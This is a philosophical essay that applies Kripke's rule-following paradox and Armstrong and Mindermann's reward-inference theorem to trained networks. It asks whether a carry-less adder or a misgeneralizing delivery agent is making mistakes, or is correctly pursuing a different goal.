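One engineer could call this network a poor adder that gets about 30% of its answers right, while another could call it a perfect carry-less adder. The two descriptions agree about every output the network would give.

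A complete table of the network's 10,000 answers wouldn't show whether the network is adding with mistakes or doing carry-less addition correctly. An engineer can count 6,975 disagreements with addition and none with carry-less addition, but the counts don't show which function is the standard. A mistake requires a difference between what a system does and what some standard calls for, and the table contains only what the system does. The function the table records can't be the standard either, because every output matches it automatically. Even if an electrical fault made the network answer 30 to 19 and 19, the network would be doing what it was disposed to do given the fault, so the answer wouldn't count as a mistake by that standard.

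Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about policies has the same structure. The network's answers fit either the goal of addition with a planner that drops carries or the goal of carry-less addition with a planner that makes no mistakes.

Smith seems to be in a better position than the network. If someone counted out 19 marbles and another 19 in front of her, she would probably take back her 28. But her readiness to accept correction is one more disposition, and a theorist has to explain why it should have more authority than her disposition to answer 28. Reiland (2024), in *Rule‐Following II*, reports that Guardo calls this the "Privilege problem". A dispositional theorist wants to base meaning on the dispositions that don't look like mistakes, and needs a reason for leaving the others out. The network has no way of reconsidering an answer, so in its case the theorist can't appeal even to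 a readiness to accept correction.

Another reply is that some functions are too contrived for anyone to mean. David Lewis argued that quus is a less natural thing to intend than plus, because adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while quus requires doing something different once the numbers get big. This may deal with quus, although Boghossian has since doubted that any notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. But it doesn't help with dropped carries, because the carry-less rule treats every column alike at every size. That rule is arguably simpler than addition, since no column affects the next, so a preference for simpler functions would favor the description on which the network never errs. It would also imply that Smith adds perfectly by a rule of her own, which is the conclusion Kripke's objection was meant to show is absurd.

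Boghossian says that a better dispositional theory would have to select which of a speaker's dispositions set the standard without already assuming what her words mean. He argues that theories which select them by appeal to ideal conditions of judgment fail. For the carry-less adder, the theory would have to justify counting the 3,025 answers that match addition as correct and the other 6,975 as defects, without assuming that the network is an adder.

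### Finitude and bounded inputs

The finitude problem concerns cases a speaker could never reach. A person lives for a limited time, and some numbers are too long for her to take in. The sceptic can therefore define a function that agrees with addition on every pair she could ever manage and gives 5 for the rest. Even if she never makes a mistake, every answer she would ever give fits both functions.

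Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions have no such limit. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. In 1989 Boghossian had some sympathy with such replies. Scientists accept laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if such gases existed, so perhaps philosophers can also say how an ideally long-lived speaker would answer. But he warned that not every idealization is legitimate. A tortoise isn't able to overtake a hare just because it would if it were much bigger and faster. He concluded that Kripke still had to show that the idealizations about speakers were illegitimate.

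By 2015 Boghossian thought that a person's dispositions to add were finite. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument, a glass could be moved to Alpha Centauri without changing its nature. But a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers, so the answers such a being would give show nothing about the person's own dispositions.

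Much of this difficulty disappears for the carry-less adder. The network accepts only 10,000 inputs, and its weights determine an answer to each, so its dispositions fully determine which function it computes on those inputs. A network that takes black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Its weights still determine an output for each image, so its dispositions also cover every input, even though there are too many for anyone to check.

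The problem returns if someone attributes to a network a function that covers inputs it cannot take. Suppose a second network gives the right sum for all 10,000 pairs. Its behavior fits addition, but it also fits a function that matches addition except that it gives 5 when either number has three or more digits. To find out what the network would do with 100 and 100, engineers would have to add input units and connections, and the answer would depend on the weights they chose. That is much like making the tortoise bigger. A network that reads digits one at a time, using the same weights at each step, is more like the glass, because it can process longer numbers without being changed until its memory or numerical precision runs out.

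Engineers can also avoid the problem by claiming only that the second network adds numbers up to 99. A similar restriction would sound strange for a person, who surely doesn't mean "addition up to the largest number I can manage". But restricting the claim doesn't help with the error problem, because 19 and 19 are well within the carry-less adder's range.

### What a speaker will say and what she should say

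Kripke thought that a dispositional theory would fail even if it got every answer right. Suppose a theorist found a set of Smith's dispositions that matched addition exactly. Those dispositions would imply that in certain circumstances she *will* answer 38, but Kripke argued that if she means addition, she *should* answer 38, whatever she actually says. He wrote, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." He thought that almost all the other objections reduce to this one.

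Boghossian's 1989 article became the standard defense of the idea. If "green" means green, he argued, the word applies correctly to green things and not to others. At one point he calls normativity "simply a new name for the familiar fact" that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. But he also describes these conditions as truths about how a speaker ought to use the word, which is a stronger claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) separates the two:

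- If "green" means green for a speaker, it is correct for her to apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
- If "green" means green for a speaker, she ought to apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

The critics accept the first statement but deny that the second follows from it. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that "correct" can be used non-normatively, to sort applications of a word into two groups, such as the true and the false, without implying that anyone should produce one rather than the other. Anandi Hattiangadi adds that nobody could apply "green" to every green thing. If people are obliged to do only what they can, the second statement cannot be true as it stands.

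Daniel Whiting, who defends the normative view, has proposed two repairs. He first proposed that a speaker ought to apply "green" to a thing *only if* it is green, which doesn't require her to do anything impossible. Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi objected that this version forbids nothing. When the thing is red, it follows only that she has no duty to call it green, not that she has a duty to refrain. Whiting then suggested that a speaker *may* apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green. This version forbids calling red things green, and it doesn't require her to apply "green" to every green thing.

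The two sides still disagree about speakers who don't care about the truth. If neither a speaker nor her audience cares whether what she says is true, Hattiangadi thinks she has no obligation to apply "green" correctly. Whiting thinks she violates an obligation if she misapplies the word, though not a serious one. Claudine Verheggen disagrees with Whiting, arguing that such a speaker chooses her word because of what it means. For example, someone who calls a red car green as a joke needs "green" to mean green. Verheggen (2011) also complained that it was still far from clear what philosophers meant when they called meaning normative.

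Boghossian and Kripke, who helped start the debate, later took a more modest position than their readers had attributed to them. Boghossian came to agree with the critics that claims about semantic correctness do not by themselves entail what he calls subjective "oughts". If someone means addition by "+", it would be correct for them to say that 68 + 57 is 125, but a conclusion about what they ought to say needs further normative assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke told a seminar in 2021 that he had only had hypothetical prescriptions in mind, which depend on something the person wants or intends. On this reading, Smith should answer 38 *if* she intends to use "+" as she has meant it.

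### Mistakes without obligations

Even if the critics are right about the "oughts", a defender of dispositions still has to address the error problem. That problem requires only that a theory leave room for incorrect answers, and an answer can be incorrect without breaching any duty. A stopped clock shows the wrong time, though it has no obligation to show the right one. Similarly, if addition is the standard for the carry-less adder, 28 is the wrong answer to 19 + 19, even if it makes no sense to tell a network what it ought to have done.

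The dispute over "ought" also doesn't affect which answers are mistakes. Whiting and Hattiangadi agree that calling a red car green is incorrect if "green" means green, and they would agree that 28 is incorrect if Smith means addition. They disagree about whether she also ought not to have given that answer. So the reply that mistakes need only conditions of correctness seems right.

The distinction between correct and incorrect outputs doesn't establish much on its own, because every function on pairs of numbers divides the network's outputs into those that match it and those that don't. By the standard of multiplication, the carry-less adder is right on exactly two pairs, (0, 0) and (2, 2), but nobody would conclude that it has made 9,998 mistakes in multiplication. Something other than this distinction has to make addition, and not multiplication, a standard for this network.

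Whether a person has made a mistake depends partly on what they were trying to do. Wright (2012), in *Replies Part I*, discusses castling, the chess move in which the king moves two squares toward a rook and the rook moves to the king's other side. A player who tries to castle but moves the king only one square has made an incorrect move. The same move may be perfectly good if the player wasn't trying to castle. Wright says that describing a move as incorrect depends on viewing it as an attempt to follow the rule. He also distinguishes *following* a rule from merely *conforming* to it. Someone who has never heard of castling, and so never castles, breaks no rule about it but doesn't follow one either. A person who is following a rule can also fail to conform to it through inattention.

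This distinction clarifies the engineers' dispute about the delivery agent. During training, the agent's trips conformed to both "go to the desk" and "go to the north door". If the first engineer is right, the agent was following the desk rule and kept following it in the new buildings, but failed to conform to it there. If the second engineer is right, the agent conformed to the desk rule during training without ever following it.

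But it is hard to say what following a rule involves. On the intuitive account that Wright examines, a person accepts a general rule, recognizes that the present case falls under it, and infers what to do. Inferring seems to mean following a rule of inference, which on this account would require another inference, and so on without end. Wright treats this as a paradox about human reasoning. An account of what makes a network's output a mistake should not depend on this kind of rule-following, since even people may be incapable of it.

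### From words to goals

A delivery agent uses no words, so the argument bears on the engineers' dispute only if it applies to goals. Kripke's sentence mentions intention as well as meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to see a particular play at a particular theater on Wednesday. Going to the theater that evening fulfills the intention, but staying home to grade exams does not. A goal likewise has conditions of satisfaction, and the sceptic can ask what gives an agent a goal with one set of conditions rather than another.

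Colin McGinn doubted that the argument could be extended from words to thoughts. A person can accidentally use an old word with a new meaning, but using a concept with a new content would just be using a different concept. Someone might say the same about goals: an agent that walks to the door has a different goal from one that walks to the desk. Boghossian replied that McGinn had misunderstood correctness, which is a relation between what an expression means at a given time and how someone uses it at that time, not between an earlier meaning and a later use. Applied to goals, the reply is that an agent can fall short of the goal it has now, whether or not it had a different one in training.

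A goal still differs from a word in an important way. When someone calls a cow a horse, she uses the word incorrectly. When an agent sets out for the desk and doesn't arrive, the goal isn't incorrect, and the agent may have done nothing wrong. Someone may have locked the corridor after it set off. An agent can also choose a bad route and reach the desk by luck. So a goal determines which trips succeed, but whether the agent made a mistake also depends on other things, such as what it could do and what information it had. The carry-less adder example doesn't show this difference because the adder's only task is to give the right answer.

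The error problem carries over to goals almost unchanged. Suppose an agent's goal is whatever it is disposed to bring about. Then the delivery agent's goal was to reach the north door in eight buildings and stand in a corridor in the other two, and it succeeded on all ten trips. This goal is the equivalent of "horse or cow". It is as much a problem for the second engineer as for the first, because she also counts the two corridor trips as failures. Even if she says the agent had a different goal, she still has to explain which parts of its behavior reveal that goal and which fall short of it.

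The finitude problem also applies to the delivery agent, and a bounded input protects against it less than it does for the adder. The adder's inputs represent the numbers it is supposed to add, whereas the agent's camera images are only evidence about a building, and different buildings can produce the same images. If someone replaced the parcel desk with a convincing cardboard copy, the agent would receive the same images and make the same moves. Even a complete list of its policy's moves for every possible series of images would not show whether its goal was to reach desks or things that look like desks from the corridor. Reiland mentions a similar case for human thought, in which people respond to table-like artworks as if they were tables.

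Much of the normativity problem, by contrast, doesn't arise for mental content or goals. Boghossian argued in 1989 that scepticism about meaning and scepticism about mental content each succeed only if the other does. Reiland thinks this ignores a difference in what the two kinds of theory have to explain. People normally speak intentionally, so a theory of word meaning should explain how the meaning guides a speaker and makes her choice of words reasonable from her own point of view. Mental representation can't always be something we do intentionally, because acting intentionally already requires some representation of what one is doing. A theory of mental content therefore doesn't have to explain guidance, but it still faces the finitude and error problems. Likewise, a theory can try to explain what makes the desk the agent's goal without showing that the agent consults the goal or could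 cite it as a reason.

Goals do support hypothetical prescriptions. In an example from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, if you want to make a hut habitable, you ought to heat it. Similarly, if the delivery agent's goal is to reach the desk, it ought to leave the north door and look elsewhere. Both engineers can accept this conditional, but the second denies that reaching the desk is the agent's goal, and the conditional gives her no reason to change her mind.

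## The view that an output is a mistake only relative to an assigned goal

One response to the engineers' dispute is that the delivery agent's eight trips to the north door were mistakes if its goal was the desk and successes if its goal was the door. On this "relative view", an output is a mistake only relative to a goal that someone assigns to the system, and no fact about the system makes one assignment the true one. Kripke gave a philosophical argument that supports the view for machines, and Armstrong and Mindermann gave a mathematical one that supports it for any agent with a policy.

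### Kripke's argument about machines

Kripke sketched the argument in a long footnote to his 1982 book and developed it in lectures two years later. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) works from a transcript of one lecture, in which Kripke stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for Wittgenstein. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a larger system. One version compares the mind to a program and the brain to the computer that runs it. Kripke asked what makes it true that a device is running one program and not another.

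Take a machine that seems to multiply. It can't count as multiplying because it gives the product of any two numbers, since no physical machine does that. Its storage is limited, its parts sometimes fail, and eventually it stops working altogether. Burgess describes a rival function called "nultiplication", with ⊗ here as its sign:

x ⊗ y = x × y, if x and y are both less than N

x ⊗ y = 0, otherwise

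N is a number so large that nobody will ever enter it. Burgess suggests a power of ten safely greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, but a person could type that number, so N should be larger. The machine's outputs then fit nultiplication exactly as well as they fit multiplication.

A device malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and physics has no notion of what a thing is supposed to do. This is Kripke's central objection to the natural reply that the machine would always give the product if it never malfunctioned. Burgess concludes that "x is malfunctioning" does not express a physical property of x. The description must also mention a program, as in "x is malfunctioning *considered as an implementation of program y*."

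For example, an ordinary computer chip that stores numbers in eight binary digits can hold nothing above 255, so it may add 200 and 100 and give 44, which is 300 minus 256. This is a mistake if the chip is meant to do ordinary addition, but correct if it is meant to start again from 0 after 255.

Physical facts settle claims about mistakes relative to a given program, such as how often the carry-less adder fails when judged as an adder. If Kripke is right, they don't settle which program to compare a device with. Burgess thinks people overlook this because most machines have designers who intended them to run a particular program. Nobody could appeal to such intentions if a device fell from the sky.

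Jeff Buechner, a philosopher who has worked on Kripke's unpublished lectures, argues in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) that finding out which function a machine computes is circular. He argues that an observer has to idealize the machine's behavior by setting its breakdowns aside, but can't tell which events are breakdowns without already knowing the function. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, illustrates this with a mechanical calculator whose jammed gear counts as working correctly, and whose freely turning gear counts as faulty, relative to an eccentric enough program.

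In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), Buechner later extended the argument from minds to computers, arguing that it threatens the usual definition of a computer as a physical machine for performing physical computations. He denies that the argument is only a "weak" scepticism, which would leave some other source of evidence available. He adds that if users settle the matter by stipulation, it is hard to say which user gets to stipulate and what that user must be competent to do.

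Several readers of Feser's post objected that an engineer could inspect the wiring. This is a good reply to the sceptic about large numbers, at least within the machine's range, because the wiring shows what the machine would do with untried inputs. But inspection doesn't help with systematic errors. An engineer who examined the carry-less adder would find that nothing passes from the units column to the tens column, but whether a connection is missing or the network never needed one depends on which function the engineer has in mind.

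Even the function a circuit computes depends on how its voltages are interpreted. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is low whenever either of its two input voltages is low. If low voltage stands for 1, the circuit computes "or", and if low voltage stands for 0, it computes "and". Burgess notes that a full statement of Kripke's relation would therefore mention a third item, the way of matching physical states to the program.

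### Normal operating conditions

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that "a very minor and natural elaboration" of the standard account of computing is enough to avoid the circle. An obvious candidate is to say that a machine computes a function if it would give that function's values under normal operating conditions.

The normal-conditions clause avoids circularity only if someone can specify the conditions without mentioning the function. Engineers can often do this, for example by specifying a temperature between 0 and 40 degrees, a steady 5-volt supply and no broken parts. If the eight-bit chip gives 44 for 200 and 100 under those conditions, it computes addition that restarts from 0 after 255. If it gives 17 when someone holds a flame to it, that answer is a malfunction. The clause can therefore identify many hardware faults.

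Someone had to choose the range from 0 to 40 degrees as normal, and probably chose it because the chip does what its makers want in that range. A sceptic could propose a chip whose proper function appears only at 90 degrees. Replacing "normal" with "usual" would avoid this problem, but then a machine always kept in an overheated cupboard could never count as malfunctioning from the heat.

The other difficulty is more serious for trained networks. The carry-less adder drops its carries at every temperature and with every part intact, so under the clause it computes carry-less addition and makes no mistakes. The reply therefore gives a fact about which function a device computes, but it also turns every stable error into a correct answer, which is the error problem again. A defender of the relative view can accept the clause, because it only describes how the device behaves and leaves open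 whether the device should be held to the function it computes.

Other writers use the notion of malfunction without trying to explain it. Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, holds that a device implements a computational model when the model accurately describes the device. One of his conditions is that the device starts in the right state unless there is outside interference or an internal malfunction. He can leave malfunction unexplained because he doesn't claim to define implementation in more basic terms, but a theory of what makes an output a mistake has to explain it.

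Koons and Pruss doubt that statements about what a system would do can explain what is normal for it. They cite "finkish" cases, in which the circumstances that would test a disposition also change it, as might happen if an agent kept learning while engineers tested it. They conclude that normality requires real powers in things, of the kind Aristotle believed in. Such powers would provide a standard that doesn't depend on an observer, but few engineers would want to use that standard to decide whether a delivery robot had made a mistake.

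### Relative without being arbitrary

Rescorla's account shows why the relative view need not imply that anyone can make any output right by choosing a suitable goal. He points out that the words of a recipe get their meaning from a community's use of them, but once they have that meaning, whether a cook followed the instruction "add salt" is an objective matter.

He also describes two machines with the same local physical properties. One belongs to a society that writes numbers in base 10, the other to a society that uses base 13. Each machine receives the numerals "115" and "20" and produces "15". In the first society, this is the correct remainder when 115 is divided by 20. In the second, the numerals stand for 187, 26 and 18, but 187 divided by 26 leaves a remainder of 5. So the output is right in one society and wrong in the other, although nothing inside the machines differs. Neither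 society can change whether the output is correct by wishing, because its notation is already in use.

Schweizer goes further in *Computation in Physical Systems*, arguing that computational descriptions rest on "interest-relative human conventions" and that no independent fact determines whether a physical system is computing at all. In *Against computational perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo rejects this family of positions, which he calls perspectivalism. A defender of the relative view about mistakes doesn't have to accept Schweizer's claim. She can agree that the carry-less adder objectively computes a particular function and deny only that this function, or any other, is automatically the one it should compute.

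### A network without a program

Kripke's argument compares a device with a program. Engineers wrote a program for the delivery agent, but it only multiplies the camera's signals by the network's weights, passes the results from layer to layer and sends the final results to the wheels. If this program ran exactly as written on all ten trips, the agent never malfunctioned as an implementation of that program, even in the two corridors.

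Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that everything people call a miscomputation is either a hardware problem or a programming error. The eight trips to the north door don't fit either category well, since the hardware worked and no programmer typed a wrong line. *Miscomputing Individualistically* defends a separate category of miscomputation, in which a system that is computing violates a norm for that computation. A system with a dead battery isn't miscomputing, because it isn't computing. But to place the eight trips in this category, we would first have to specify which norm applies to the network.

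The company chose an objective that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the parcel desk. Unlike a program, an objective scores results without prescribing steps. If a calculator departs from its program, an engineer can look for the first instruction it failed to carry out. No step on the way to the north door broke an instruction, because the objective contains none. It only assigns each trip a score of 0.

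The training objective also specifies a network's behavior less fully than a program would, because very different policies can earn the same reward throughout training. Feser reports a parallel argument from Buechner that, for any program natural selection might have put into the brain, some other program would have had equal survival value. Whether the designers' intentions can settle which alternative is the right one is a separate question.

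*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) argues that whether software can malfunction as other artifacts do depends on the level of abstraction at which one describes it. The delivery agent has no failures when described at the level of its code and ten when described at the level of the company's objective. The second engineer's position requires a third description, in which the agent pursues the north door and fails twice. Kripke's relation then needs a goal in place of a program, so that it reads "x is making a mistake *considered as pursuing goal R*."

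### Three goals for the delivery agent

Armstrong and Mindermann's planners and reward functions give this relation a precise form. A reward function R assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each state, and a planner p turns it into a policy. The pair is compatible with an agent whose policy is π if

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy, so watching the agent for longer would add no information. They count false beliefs as part of the planner.

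Suppose for simplicity that each trip's score depends only on where the delivery agent ends up. The table gives three compatible pairs. Each planner must also include whatever fault left the agent stuck in two of the ten buildings.

| Goal | Planner | Score at the door | Score at the desk | Score in a corridor | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the door | Rational: heads for the highest score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
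| Reach the desk | Misinformed: heads for the highest score, but places every desk by the north door | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Avoid the door | Anti-rational: heads for the lowest score | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best it could have done by a given reward function. Starting from a state s,

Reg(π, R)(s) = V\*(s) − V^π(s)

where V\*(s) is the expected total reward of the best policy for R, and V^π(s) is that of the agent's own policy. If the goal is the door, the agent loses nothing on eight trips and 1 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.2. If the goal is the desk, it loses 1 every time. If the goal is to avoid the door, it loses 1 on each of the eight trips, and its only good results came when it got stuck.

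Regret measures exactly how badly an agent is doing relative to a goal. Once the goal is specified, calculating regret requires no further judgment, but the agent's policy doesn't determine what the goal is.

The three pairs differ in what their planners would do with another goal, since a planner is supposed to return a policy for *every* reward function. If all three received the goal of reaching the desk, the rational planner would go to the desk, the misinformed planner would go to the door, and the anti-rational planner would go anywhere but the desk. But the delivery agent has at most one goal, so an observer sees what its planner does with a single input and doesn't know what that input is. A second agent with the same planner and a different goal would help only if the observer could identify that agent's goal, which raises the same problem.

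### Why any goal will fit

The table could include any other goal, since a planner can ignore the goal it receives and always return the agent's policy. In the second part of their theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that policy. Knowing the complete policy therefore rules out no goals, and it rules out only the planners that can't produce that policy.

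Theorists already knew of milder ways in which behavior fails to determine reward. Doubling every score leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is harmless because the order of preference stays the same too. Two goals may also lead to the same actions in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in enough other environments. Anyone who assumed that the agent was rational and well informed could use the ten new buildings to tell the door from the desk in this way. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even when the observer knows what the agent does in every environment.

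They also consider how bad the results of this ignorance could be. Suppose a helper wants to give an agent whatever it prefers but has no idea what that is. A result by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which its regret (how far it falls short of the best policy) is at least half the worst possible. This is because every reward function has an opposite. Suppose the best policy for some goal scores 1 and the worst scores −1, so the worst possible regret is 2. If the helper's policy scores 0 or less, its regret is at least 1. If it scores more than 0, reversing the goal changes the sign of every score. The helper's policy then scores below 0 and the policy that scored −1 scores 1, so the helper's regret is more than 1.

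These results depend on allowing every planner, however strange. Armstrong and Mindermann say that such a result is unsurprising without any assumptions about planning, and they compare it to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is alone. The more interesting question is whether a modest assumption about planning would be enough to avoid this result.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

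Most people would say that the anti-rational pair is needlessly complicated. Kripke considered a similar reply about multiplication, that a person means the simplest function her answers approximate. According to Burgess, Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting, so the sceptic could raise the same doubt again.

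Armstrong and Mindermann use the most general measure they know of, called Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any agent:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner returns the same policy whatever the goal.
- The agent wants to take exactly the actions it does take, each of which scores 1, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate score.
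- The agent wants to avoid exactly those actions, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate score.

The proof that these pairs are among the simplest has two steps. First, no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy. Second, each degenerate pair is hardly more complex than the policy, because a short program can build the pair from the policy. Suppose the shortest description of the delivery agent's policy takes 10,000 bits and the program for each conversion takes at most 50. Every compatible pair then needs at least 9,950 bits, and each degenerate pair needs at most 10,050. So no compatible pair, however sensible, can be more than 100 bits simpler than the degenerate ones.

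Reversing a goal adds little complexity for a similar reason. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. Applying −p to −R reverses the goal twice and gives the original policy. Describing the new pair takes little more than two extra minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent trying to reach the door from one trying to avoid it.

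Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Limiting the complexity of only the goal or only the planner doesn't either, because each degenerate pair already has a trivial goal or a trivial planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but not mixtures that use one pair in some situations and another in the rest. It also wouldn't exclude reversed pairs, because reversal makes both parts only slightly longer.

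One weak point in the argument is its choice of programming language. A language could encode the sensible pair as the single symbol "0" and all the others as very long strings, which would make the sensible pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, which seems fair, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. Kripke's complaint about measures of simplicity therefore applies to both sides.

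They only conjecture their final claim, that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They support it with evidence that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account of a person's planner would have to specify the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

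This evidence doesn't apply to the delivery agent, which has no known intricate biases. "Heads for the north door and gets stuck in certain corridors" may be about the shortest description of its policy. A sensible pair might then be as simple as the degenerate ones, but that wouldn't be a reason to choose it over them. The first engineer's account needs only one more clause than the second's, about where the agent takes the desk to be. The door account is therefore slightly simpler, but a difference that small could disappear if both accounts were written in another programming language.

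David Lewis's idea of naturalness offers another way to select among candidate goals, based on divisions in reality rather than length of description. Burgess compares it to a diamond cutter's hammer, whose imprecise taps still split a crystal along one of its natural planes, but he finds the idea impossible to believe. In any case, parcel desks and north doors are both fairly arbitrary features of office buildings, so it is hard to see how either could be more natural than the other.

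### What extra assumptions add

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. They think an observer can do it with suitable normative assumptions about goals and planners. The most common assumption is that the agent is noisily rational, which means that it usually chooses better options but sometimes chooses worse ones at random. In the standard version, the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value. For a choice between the door and the desk, this gives

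ln [P(door) / P(desk)] = β · [R(door) − R(desk)]

where β represents how reliably the agent chooses what it values.

Suppose an agent can see both places and goes to the door on 88 trips out of 100. The left-hand side is ln(88/12), or about 2. If β is 2, the agent values the door 1 more than the desk. If β is −2, it values the desk 1 more than the door and tends to choose what it likes less. The behavior determines only the product on the right-hand side. Assuming that β is positive excludes anti-rational agents, but this assumption is so natural that people can easily overlook that it didn't come from the data.

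But people's mistakes are often systematic, and an observer who treats repeated mistakes as random noise, as noisy rationality does, will infer the wrong goal. Some researchers therefore model particular biases. Evans and colleagues infer people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning, and other work that Armstrong and Mindermann cite estimates how far ahead players plan in simple economic games. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a more flexible method, which they call a promising first try. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit an agent that errs systematically.

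These methods work when their assumptions are true, so the theorem does not show that goals are unknowable in practice. They are best at ruling out the pair that nobody believed. Any reasonable list of planners will leave out the anti-rational one, but it should include agents with false beliefs, since trained networks might well have them. That list still includes both engineers' accounts. To choose between them, an observer would need some idea of how likely a network is to end up with a fixed assumption about where desks are, compared with a fixed preference for north doors, and no general principle of rationality provides that.

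Later papers on goal misgeneralization assume how the planner works and study what that leaves undetermined. Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) both do this by including competence in their definitions. Even with this assumption, training behavior doesn't always identify the goal, and neither paper shows how to identify a goal and an unknown planner together.

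Evidence from inside an agent may help identify its goal when its behavior can't. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. Her call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. If a readable program made her decisions, one could check whether it estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when that chance was above one half, or estimated it from Bob's behavior and called when it was below one half.

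This depends on the program's variables standing for what their names suggest. Someone would have to show that the quantity labeled as her chance of winning represents that chance. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this problem. It is worse for the delivery agent, because its weights have no names.

They also ask how people manage to agree about one another's goals if the theorem applies to them too. They answer that people share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation. This explains the agreement but doesn't show that the assumptions are true, and assumptions that work for people may not work for a network. When both engineers dismiss the anti-rational pair, they may be relying on a habit of interpretation they acquired by dealing with other people.

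### What prediction needs

The relative view's strength is that it may be all a company needs. All compatible pairs yield the same policy, so they predict the same behavior from the delivery agent in every building, including those it has never entered. Someone who knew the whole policy could predict every trip without assigning a goal.

In practice, nobody knows the agent's whole policy, and a goal is a convenient way to extrapolate from a few trips. "It goes to the north door" summarizes eight trips and predicts the next. "It wants the desk and assumes that desks are by north doors" predicts the same thing. The two accounts may make different predictions if the company puts up a sign pointing to the desk, since a misinformed agent should follow a sign it can read. But the agent's response to signs is also part of its policy. If it ignores the sign, the engineer who says it wants the desk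 can add that it can't read. If it follows the sign, the other engineer can say that its goal was always to go wherever signs point, and to the north door when there are none. The company can use whichever account needs fewer changes without deciding which goal the agent really had.

Changes to the agent itself are a harder test. If the company could correct every fault in the agent's planner without changing its goal, a door-seeking agent would still go to the door, a desk-seeking agent would start delivering parcels, and a door-avoiding agent would stay away from the door. The original policy doesn't settle which prediction is right, so it matters which pair of planner and goal the company uses to plan its repairs.

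A defender of the relative view can accept this and treat the repair as another experiment. If correcting the agent's map sends it to the desks, then the desk is a more useful goal to assign, because it helps predict both where the agent walks and how changes to the agent affect its behavior. She can also say that the agent was mistaken relative to that goal and that a better map removed the mistake. She would deny only that the repair's success reveals a further fact about what the agent had been trying to do.

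This view is more convincing for a delivery agent than for a person. Armstrong and Mindermann wanted machines to serve human preferences, and a machine that serves a person has to decide whether to take her to the desk, take her to the door or keep her away from it. If different accounts of her goals predict the same behavior, those predictions don't help the machine choose. The company doesn't have to serve its delivery agent's preferences. It knows where it wants its parcels to go, so it can judge the agent by that goal and look for whatever change gets them there.

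## The view that mistakes are what disappears under favorable conditions

On the favorable-conditions view, a system aims at what it would achieve if nothing interfered, and its mistakes are the departures that interference causes. An archer who misses in a gusty wind was still aiming at the target, because she would have hit it in still air. Similarly, if the delivery agent would have gone to the desk under good conditions, its eight trips to the north door were mistakes. Whether they were mistakes is therefore a fact to discover, whereas on the relative view they were mistakes only relative to a goal that someone assigned to the agent.

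### Interference

A disposition can be present without being manifested. A poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, but someone who takes the antidote in time survives. The antidote stops the poison from doing more harm without removing its power to kill. Philosophers call such a factor a mask. On the favorable-conditions view, a network makes a mistake when something masks its disposition to succeed.

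This view handles the agent's two corridor trips well. Suppose the agent's wheels slipped because the floors in those buildings had just been polished. On a dry floor it would have continued to the north door, so standing in a corridor was never its goal, even though it was disposed to end up there on a slippery floor. The simple dispositional theory could not distinguish the agent's goal from where it was disposed to end up.

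Linguists rely on a similar idea. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, which is her knowledge of the language, from her performance, which is how she uses it on a particular occasion, when tiredness or a short memory may interfere. On this distinction, someone who loses track of a long sentence has made an error of performance and has not switched to a different grammar.

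This view has to say which conditions are favorable, and that is hard. A steady voltage and unbroken parts are not enough, since the carry-less adder drops carries even then. To count those dropped carries as mistakes, the view needs better conditions under which the network would carry, and it has to describe them without calling them "the conditions under which it adds correctly". Boghossian makes the same point about color. If favorable conditions can be defined as those in which a person can't be wrong about a property, then every property has them.

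### Why the list of good conditions stays open

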